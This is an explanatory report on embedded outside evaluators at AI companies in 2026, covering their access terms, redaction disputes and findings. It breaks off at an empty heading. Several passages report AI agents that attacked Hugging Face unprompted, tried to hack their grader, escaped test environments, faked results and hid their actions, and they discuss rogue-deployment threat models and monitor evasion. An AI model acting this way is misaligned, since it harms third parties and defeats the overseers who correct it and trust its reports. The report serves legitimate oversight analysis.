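# Embedded AI evaluators and external oversight: how they relate to researcher access, regulation and public transparency

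## What is an embedded evaluator, and what other outside oversight is there?

An embedded evaluator is a person or team from an outside organisation who works inside an AI company, with access to its internal systems and staff, to assess its models or practices. The arrangement is new in AI. Until autumn 2026, outsiders who tested the most capable models mostly worked from their own offices, using whatever version the company provided. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to giving outside evaluators something close to an employee's access, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said it would do the same.

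Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, do much of their own safety testing and write up the results themselves. They publish a system card with a new model, describing its tests, capabilities and safeguards. Some also publish risk reports, which use evidence to argue how much risk their models pose. Anthropic's documents of this kind run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in an essay on the subject that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, singled this out as the essay's most telling line. Embedding evaluators takes some of that choice away from the company, though how much depends on the terms.

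### Other ways to check a company

To see how embedding differs from the alternatives, suppose outsiders want to check a developer's announcement that a monitoring system reads everything its AI agents do on the company's own computers, and that a person investigates every alarm. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools.)

An embedded evaluator can inspect an AI company's practices directly. She can open the logs, count the alarms, pick twenty of them and ask the engineer on duty what happened with each. She may also find something nobody thought to mention, such as a week when the monitor was off. Amodei described this kind of checking when he wrote, in a passage that appears in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, that embedded evaluators can check practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

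An evaluator who tests the model from outside the company can learn much less than an embedded one. Outside testers often have only black-box access, which means they can send inputs to the model and read its outputs but can't see its weights (the numbers set by training), its training data or the company's records. They may well discover that the model misbehaves when given the chance, but they can't find out whether anyone at the company reads the alarms. People in the field call both embedded and outside work "third-party evaluation" because the assessor is neither the developer nor its customer, so the term covers assessors who differ greatly in what they can know.

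Independent researchers choose their own questions, and no company commissions their work. They use public models or what a researcher access programme provides, which may be models, data, credits or permission to test. A university group could build a monitor like the one in the example and show that agents can evade it. That result would be useful evidence about monitors in general, but not about whether this company's monitor was running on a particular day.

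A government inspector acts under a law, and can demand a company's alarm logs only if that law grants the power to do so. A company that refuses such a demand risks a penalty. The inspector also has to know enough to ask for the right file.

In public disclosure, the company publishes a statement that anyone may read, either by choice or because a law requires it. No outsider visits the company, so readers of the announcement about the monitor learn only what the company decided to tell them. But the announcement also gives them a fixed claim that a journalist, a rival or a court can later check against the facts.

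Any of these kinds of oversight can include an audit, which is an assessment against a stated standard or claim that ends in a conclusion others can rely on. The conclusion makes it an audit, so an auditor may work inside the company for months or never enter the building. An embedded evaluator who tests the claim about the monitor and signs a conclusion for the public or a regulator to use is doing an audit. An evaluator who looks for whatever seems worrying is not, though that work may be more valuable. Amodei's outline for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists "testing and auditing" and "embedded evaluators" as separate principles.

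### Five questions to ask of any overseer

Forms of outside oversight differ in who chooses the overseer and whom the overseer answers to. A company that picks its own overseer can pick a lenient one, or decline to renew a strict one. Overseers also differ in what they can see, and someone who has only the finished model cannot say much about how the company trained it. What they may publish can be limited by editorial control, meaning the company's power to approve, change or block the text, and by redaction, the removal of specified confidential information before publication. The consequences of a bad finding range from criticism in a report to an order to withdraw a product.

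| Arrangement | Who chooses the overseer | What it can see | What it may publish | To whom it answers | What follows from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluation | The company | Internal systems, records and staff, within agreed limits | Findings, less agreed redactions | Its own organisation, under contract with the company | Publicity; the company decides on any remedy |
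| Testing from outside | The company, if it grants early access | The model's behaviour, sometimes more | What the contract allows | Its own organisation, under any contract | The company decides |
| Independent research | The researchers themselves | Public models, plus anything an access programme offers | Nearly anything, within the terms of use | Employers, funders and peers | Public criticism |
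| Government inspection | The state | What the law lets it demand | What the law allows | Ministers, legislators and courts | Orders or penalties, where the law provides them |
| Public disclosure | Nobody: any reader may check | What the company publishes | Anything | Nobody | Lost reputation; sometimes legal liability |
| Audit | The company, a regulator or a law | What the auditor needs to test the claim | A conclusion, often without the evidence | Whoever commissioned it, and those who rely on it | An adverse conclusion, with whatever effect the rules give it |

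These are the usual cases, and real arrangements can fit more than one row. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is part of the state, but it tests models that companies voluntarily share with it. The table still shows the weakness of embedding, which is that evaluators may see a great deal, but the company picks them and decides what to do about their findings.

### The tests of 2023

Embedding grew out of the looser practice of giving outside evaluators early access to models. In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic gave early access to GPT-4 and Claude to ARC Evals, a small team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The team later became a separate organisation, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which develops methods for measuring what AI models can do and how dangerous that might be.

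OpenAI let the team test several versions of GPT-4 but did not let it fine-tune them (train them further on the team's own tasks). The team also did not get the version that OpenAI released, which mattered because that model could take in longer texts and solved problems better, and weakness in both areas had limited the earlier versions in the team's tests. OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-4's system card that reliably judging the released model's risky capabilities would require experiments on the final version, with the team doing its own fine-tuning.

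Some people nonetheless thought the exercise was an audit. METR later asked them not to call it one, and described the work on both models as "informal pilots of what an audit might involve", or as research collaborations. Its reasons closely match the questions above. The work took place under a non-disclosure agreement, so the team had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. Nobody had formally committed to letting the results affect the decision to release. The team also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

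Even a better team with better methods would have had these three problems. METR said at the time that it wanted, but did not yet have, formal arrangements and access commitments for third-party evaluators.

By 2026 a handful of other small organisations worked on the same problems:

- Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their developers or work covertly against them.
- Transluce builds tools for examining how AI systems behave and what goes on inside them.
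- Redwood Research studies safeguards that should hold even if a model is actively trying to defeat them.
- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on how audits of frontier developers ought to run.

Most evaluators of this kind are nonprofits, and they drew little attention until that autumn, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report.

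### What Amodei promised

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to. The agents also tried to hack the "grader", the system that scored their performance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave this incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. The other was that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors. He warned that a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, and said that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

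The essay sets out three steps, and embedded evaluators are the first. Amodei asked every frontier company to give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", and named METR as an example. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, and would report incidents. They would also help assess alignment, meaning whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intend, in "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Amodei wrote that "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now", whereas the other two steps, coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments worldwide, depend on other people.

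Amodei said evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and "permissions mostly comparable to what internal risk assessment teams have", according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. They could also talk to employees directly. The promise on publication went well beyond the 2023 terms. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei wrote that evaluators could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control, and that the company could remove sensitive information but not findings merely because they were unfavourable.

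That is a serious offer, and it answers two of METR's three old complaints, those about access and disclosure. It does less for the third, because verifying, reporting and helping to assess don't give evaluators the power to stop a training run or delay a release. Infobae made a similar point, that letting others check what Anthropic does is different from slowing it down. The word "mostly" also leaves unclear how far the evaluator's permissions would fall short of the staff's. A month after the essay, as Formosa Deportiva noted, nobody had settled who should pay the evaluators, how much access they would get or how reporting would be structured.

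Amodei cited banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors in a bank alongside its employees. The comparison fits the evaluators' workspace and building access, but is otherwise weaker because bank supervisors work for the state and banks cannot refuse them. Amodei seems to have recognized this difference, as he also called on governments to require other frontier companies to match the commitment.

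### What Altman promised

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X the same day: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. According to the Brazilian report *Altman e Musk endossam fala de CEO da Anthropic* (2026), OpenAI would give outside evaluators continuous access, similar to that of employees, to follow its safety practices, and would have more to share soon.

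The pledge as reported covered the kind of access and its continuity, but left for later who the evaluators would be, when they would start and what they could publish. The word "match" was also ambiguous, which has turned out to matter. It could mean accepting all of Amodei's terms, including the one about unfavourable findings, or only expressing general support within hours of a rival's essay.

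### What the White House Accord promised

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to four layers of control. Internal controls monitor the models, an internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Under the fourth layer, as quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company is to bring in "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to check that its controls work properly, including how it monitors its models and detects problems.

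This is much less than Amodei had offered. The clause calls for either an auditor or an evaluator, and a firm that visited once a year could satisfy it. It does not mention employee-like access. The outsider assesses the company's controls, whereas Amodei's evaluators would also help assess the alignment of models and of the process that produces them. The reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers provides for publishing them.

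The Accord is also not legally binding, although Trump called it "morally binding". According to The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, it sets no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance, names no auditors and sets no technical standards for what they must test. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and work out standards together. Until they do, an auditor will have little to measure a company against except the company's own account of what its controls should achieve. Each company can also choose its own auditor, who needs no government licence. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts that freedom as a strength, and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, might punish companies that break public promises. That would make the Accord easier to enforce than it appears,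 but the theory is untested.

The White House later announced, after a meeting with the companies, that they had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and would aim to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. In that announcement, the auditor's task is "to monitor model safety", which is broader and vaguer than checking whether controls work.

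In November Amodei described the Accord as advocating "similar steps across the industry" to his own. This overstates the similarity, because a company could comply with the Accord without embedding any outside evaluators. The difference has already caused a dispute. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors and presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's pledge of 12 September and that the agreements fell short of it.

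## On what terms have AI companies let evaluators in?

Anthropic and OpenAI made similar promises in September, but by mid-November had agreed quite different terms with evaluators. Anthropic gave six people from METR most of the access its own risk assessors have. OpenAI gave four organisations one specific job each and the access it thought that job needed. Publication was contentious at both companies, because if evaluators publish nothing, only the company learns from their work, however much access they had.

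### The argument over editorial control

METR and Redwood Research had recently worked under restrictive terms. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents. They could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood had no right to disclose those redactions on their own, so readers of the summary could not tell whether anything important was missing.

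Amodei's essay seemed to rule out such terms for embedded evaluators, and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Yet two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take what they had learned to a rival. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

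Companies have reason to fear leaks, because their training methods are among their most valuable secrets. But an evaluator may need to know those methods to judge whether training has taught a model to cheat. A clause that protects "confidential information" without defining it can therefore let a company keep most of the evidence out of a report. Reuters saw one contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

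Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports until they had established a working relationship. This is only a partial denial, since it confirms that new firms need Anthropic's approval. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. This account is hard to reconcile with the terms of the summer exercise.

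One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had softened its position by 8 October, at least towards some evaluators. On 14 October METR published its own proposals, asking developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

Better contracts would not remove all of a company's influence over a report. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their August report on the Hugging Face attack after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from these edits and OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. A company can also influence a report without asking for changes. METR and Redwood acknowledged that they worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this worry affected their decisions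 about drafting, editing and redaction.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic would instead show evaluators the material in private and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. It is building three tiers of access, which Reuters described as follows.

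| Tier | What evaluators see | Do they need approval to publish? | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | What a narrow investigation requires | Yes | SecureBio |
| Middle | More information | No, but Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators can challenge in public | No evaluator reported in October |
| Top | Employee-like access | No, on similar terms to the middle tier | METR |

Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without permission, unlike those in the lowest tier. The top tier gives much deeper access than the middle one but similar publication rights. The tier Anthropic puts evaluators in therefore matters more than how many it announces.

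### METR's terms at Anthropic

The six METR staff have the laptops, office space and near-employee access to internal tools that Amodei promised in September. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This may well be more useful than the laptops, because an engineer who remembers that a monitor was off for a week can mention it in conversation, and the METR team can then check the logs.

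Customer data, legally privileged information (confidential exchanges between the company and its lawyers) and details of model architecture (the design of the neural network) are off limits. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) and the later Reuters report describe these as information METR does not get, but an earlier Reuters version, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists them as subjects that Anthropic can redact from METR's reports. Infobae's version is probably right because it quotes Anthropic's own wording on what employees may share, though the same categories could apply to both access and redaction.

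The difference matters because an evaluator can take a fact into account even if the company later redacts it, but not if the company never shares it. Excluding architecture could weaken an evaluation, because some designs might let a model do more of its reasoning internally instead of writing it out. Evaluators who did not know this could put too much trust in a monitor that reads the written reasoning.

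Anthropic can require METR to redact information in narrow, predefined categories, but it cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. For example, if METR concludes that a monitor is unreliable and Anthropic redacts the evidence, METR can still publish the conclusion, say that the evidence is missing and add that it considers the redaction unjustified. Readers couldn't check the conclusion, but they would know there is a dispute, and a regulator would know what to ask for.

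A company can remove a lot of evidence even when the evaluator has the right to discuss redactions, as a separate METR study of Anthropic shows. The study examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, under terms that let the company redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. It includes a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. Redaction was a much smaller problem in an exercise that METR ran with four developers early in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

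Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster. He also pointed out that the study began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

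The study shows what could go wrong with the October terms, although it did not test them and they should be stricter on Anthropic. If the "narrow" categories turn out to cover anything that might help a rival train models faster, they will cover much of the evidence that METR most wants to cite.

### SecureBio and Faculty

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, has a much smaller job in the lowest tier. It has already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

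A narrow review can still be valuable if the reviewer sees enough information. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a LessWrong post on Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks from its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, found that the company relied largely on subjective evidence and had disclosed no independent assessment of the non-public information. Citing SecureBio's earlier work, the reviewers argued that an outsider could draw public conclusions about the risk if Anthropic shared all the non-public data behind its judgement and answered follow-up questions. SecureBio's current terms don't fit that proposal well, because its conclusions will become public only if Anthropic approves them.

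Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, has a broader job. AFP reported in September that Faculty would evaluate Anthropic's models and "red-team" them (deliberately try to make them misbehave). The plans also include assessing whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic is funding this work directly, which raises a question about independence.

Anthropic called Faculty its first embedded evaluator before the two had worked out what evaluators could see and how they would report. In mid-October it said all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. It was also in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

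### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI started with the question to be answered, then decided what access that question required. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces its answers. Two of the pilots concern reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success.

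| Evaluator | Question | Main materials | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to subvert the safeguards on themselves or their successors, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and code, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and did its tests and monitors miss any? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redactions |
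| Transluce | How good and how complete are OpenAI's own tests of alignment? | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents | One report, on released models only, after redactions |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal during training, and can that help to correct it? | Model internals and training runs | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

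Apollo's placement is the longest of those with a stated length. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that determined testing does not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will write two reports, one on the first claim and one on the other three, and both will list the questions it could not assess.

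OpenAI limits Apollo to agreed claims, particular models and set periods. It can withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not merely because the material might look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may also redact confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

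METR can set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments at OpenAI, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed in October. The two have also provisionally agreed on a wider test of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope. OpenAI's descriptions of the METR and Goodfire pilots, as quoted by thezvi, do not give the length of either.

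Transluce has been the most open about its terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay from early December, with access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Its staff can also read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

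That committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, but the public will not. The restriction on internal models is more serious than ordinary redaction because it covers results as well as evidence. If Transluce discovered that an unreleased model deceives its users, it could tell the committee but could not publish anything about it. In Transluce's pilot, the public will hear nothing about internal models, even though Apollo Research had argued in September, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), that some of the most severe risks may arise while companies use models internally, often long before release.

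Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to oversight. Its researchers will use the company's own software to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Thezvi thought this looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", which seems fair. The help may make OpenAI's models safer, but nobody has asked Goodfire to tell the public whether OpenAI is doing its job well.

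### How Apollo's attestation rule works

Apollo's agreement includes a rule about what Apollo can publish from conversations with OpenAI staff. The rule relies on attestation, a formal statement by the company that a fact given to an evaluator is true, such as an engineer's report that a monitor was off for a week.

1. Apollo first needs permission to have the conversation. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before they discuss anything of substance.
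2. Apollo can't publish the engineer's remark simply because the engineer made it. It can use the remark as a lead and look for evidence elsewhere, such as a gap in the monitor's logs.
3. If Apollo establishes the fact independently, it can publish without an attestation, subject to the usual redactions.
4. If it can't, it asks OpenAI to attest that the monitor was off. Apollo can publish the information if OpenAI does so.
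5. If OpenAI declines, the information stays out of the report. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

There is a sensible case for such a rule, because an engineer may misremember and a company will find it hard to disown a fact it has formally attested to. But the rule works worst for facts that leave no record, and people often need interviews to discover those. For example, a manager might have told staff to ignore an alarm without writing anything down.

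Asking for an attestation also reveals to OpenAI what Apollo has heard. If only three people could have known it, the engineer who told Apollo has a reason to keep quiet next time. The private staff interviews that METR requested in October would have handled this problem better.

### Do the pilots keep Altman's promise?

Altman had promised access like an employee's, and many safety researchers said the pilots fell far short of it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, gave the most specific criticism in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. OpenAI's descriptions of the pilots, as thezvi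 quotes them, are consistent with her count of two. Those for Apollo and Transluce include researchers "who can provide context", while those for METR and Goodfire do not.

Thezvi added that no pilot covers what he considers an embedded evaluator's main function, which is to check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is mostly right. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch subversion, and METR may test the monitors again, but nobody has the job of going through OpenAI's commitments and finding out which ones it keeps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the assessors could investigate, and had given each of them different terms. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, as it discloses.)

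Some of the sharpest criticism came from safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", and called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled that during his last week there, auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these talks were happening when Altman had already made the commitment, and nobody had a good answer. Both men have a quarrel with OpenAI, but they saw more of the company than the other critics did.

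OpenAI has defended the pilots as a beginning. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors would get "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". A spokesperson told NPR, in the same report, that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved. OpenAI argued in the announcement, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes at length, that the access it provides gives assessors the context to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".

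All of that can be true even if the access is not employee-like. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Apollo called for employee-equivalent access in September, then described the terms it accepted in November as an ambitious first step. OpenAI has therefore not kept Altman's promise so far.

OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, covering more models, with deeper access to the alignment tests and information about how test results affect decisions to release a model. This access would be longer and broader than in the pilot but still temporary, whereas Altman promised continuous access.

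### Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord, which does not require them to embed anyone. Google and Meta also took part in METR's exercise early in 2026, alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. That was more than outside testers often get. But METR assessed only the month from 16 February to 16 March, so the exercise did not give it the continuing access it now has at Anthropic.

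Microsoft did not sign the Accord. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea of embedded evaluators in September but did not commit Microsoft to letting any in. He also cautioned that a handful of entities should not control oversight.

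## What have evaluators learned inside, and what could they not check?

The placements Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in the autumn are too recent to show much. The best evidence of what inside access achieves comes from METR's other work in 2026, when companies let it in for one purpose and a limited time. METR learned things no outsider could have found out. But the companies ruled out some of the questions that mattered most, and the largest investigation produced more evidence than people could read.

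### Could agents go rogue inside four companies?

In its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using for their own work in February and March. METR examined whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running by themselves without any human knowing or giving permission. For example, an agent asked to fix some code might start copies of itself on spare computers and keep them running.

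Each company gave METR access to its best internal models and nonpublic information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR combined this with system cards, other published work, and its own tests of internal and public models. It then assessed whether agents had the means to start a rogue deployment, a motive to try, and an opportunity to get past the safeguards.

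METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could survive strong security and monitoring. It expected this to change substantially within months. METR also documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some escaped from test environments, faked results or tried to hide what they had done.

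METR's answer depended on what permissions the model had inside the company and who was watching it. Black-box tests could not have shown either, though they might have shown that the model was willing to cheat. METR's forecast also looks sound, given that in July OpenAI's agents spent days cooperating on an attack that nobody had authorised. OpenAI had started the agents itself, so this was not strictly a rogue deployment, but the company took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

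METR openly acknowledged the exercise's weaknesses. Any company could have left at any point before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have told anyone, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company joined and then left. If companies with worse results were more likely to leave, the published findings are too favourable.

The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only when it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it called subjective. Several interesting details that supported METR's main claims were removed without a note. METR's statement that the companies had redacted nothing important therefore reflects its own opinion of what was important.

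METR voluntarily left out some unflattering claims, explaining that they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. That sounds like ordinary editorial caution, although evaluators who need a company's cooperation may demand stronger proof for criticism than for praise. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies. As a result, readers cannot learn which one had the weakest safeguards, and no company loses anything by having them.

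The companies had no right to approve the final text. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit some reports for approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. All these compromises would tend to make the report gentler on the companies, which makes its main conclusion, that small rogue deployments were plausible, more credible.

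### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

For Anthropic, METR has instead checked arguments that the company had already written down. Anthropic gives METR a risk report and some non-public evidence, and METR publishes its opinion on whether the evidence supports the report's conclusions. METR's (2026) list of publications includes five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026.

A company can change a report while reviewers are assessing it. In March METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the March one. It published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences between them. This is good practice because publishing only the second review would hide anything the company got wrong in the first version.

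#### The May review

METR's review in May shows that an evaluator can reject a company's argument and publish the rejection. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6.

METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the questions was a problem. Earlier METR research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no", which matters more in a small sample.

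METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it. If a team does a year's work in six months with AI's help, it reaches any dangerous capability six months sooner.

METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The weakness of Anthropic's evidence matters because a survey that can't detect danger could produce the same reassuring result for a more dangerous model.

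METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and wrote a second review that anticipated the changes. The updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

#### Did Anthropic change anything?

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, addressed the danger that METR said the February report had missed. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI assistance was making its research significantly faster, though it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace.

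METR's criticism may have prompted this, but Anthropic also had other reasons. Its models had improved, and rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that they had reached the top of its best task-based tests, which could therefore no longer measure further progress. It is also unclear whether Anthropic changed its risk rating for automated research. The blog says the rating stayed at "low", with less conviction than before, but METR gave the February rating as "very low", which would mean Anthropic raised it.

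The August report also shows that a review covering only part of a document can miss problems outside its scope. Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests, and therefore revised an earlier judgement about chemical and biological risks. METR's reviews in March and May were unlikely to find the gap because they dealt with sabotage and automated research.

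#### The October and November reviews

METR reviewed two sections of the August report separately. Its October review covered the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with the wrong goals could do serious damage. Anthropic had raised its rating for that risk from "very low" to "low". A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* probably refers to this review: "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". If so, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but criticized how the company had reached it, much as it had in May.

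In November, after comparing the public version of the August report with a private version and other non-public data, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. This was more serious than METR's criticism of Anthropic's reasoning in May, which a careful reader of the public report could partly have made as well. Only someone with the private material could have made the November criticism with any confidence.

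Anthropic's report came out in mid-August and covered events up to 15 July. METR's review, with the correction, did not follow until 5 November, so for almost twelve weeks the public had only Anthropic's version. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in overseeing the company, could have asked for an external review of the report itself but had not done so when the report appeared.

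#### How fast was Anthropic really moving?

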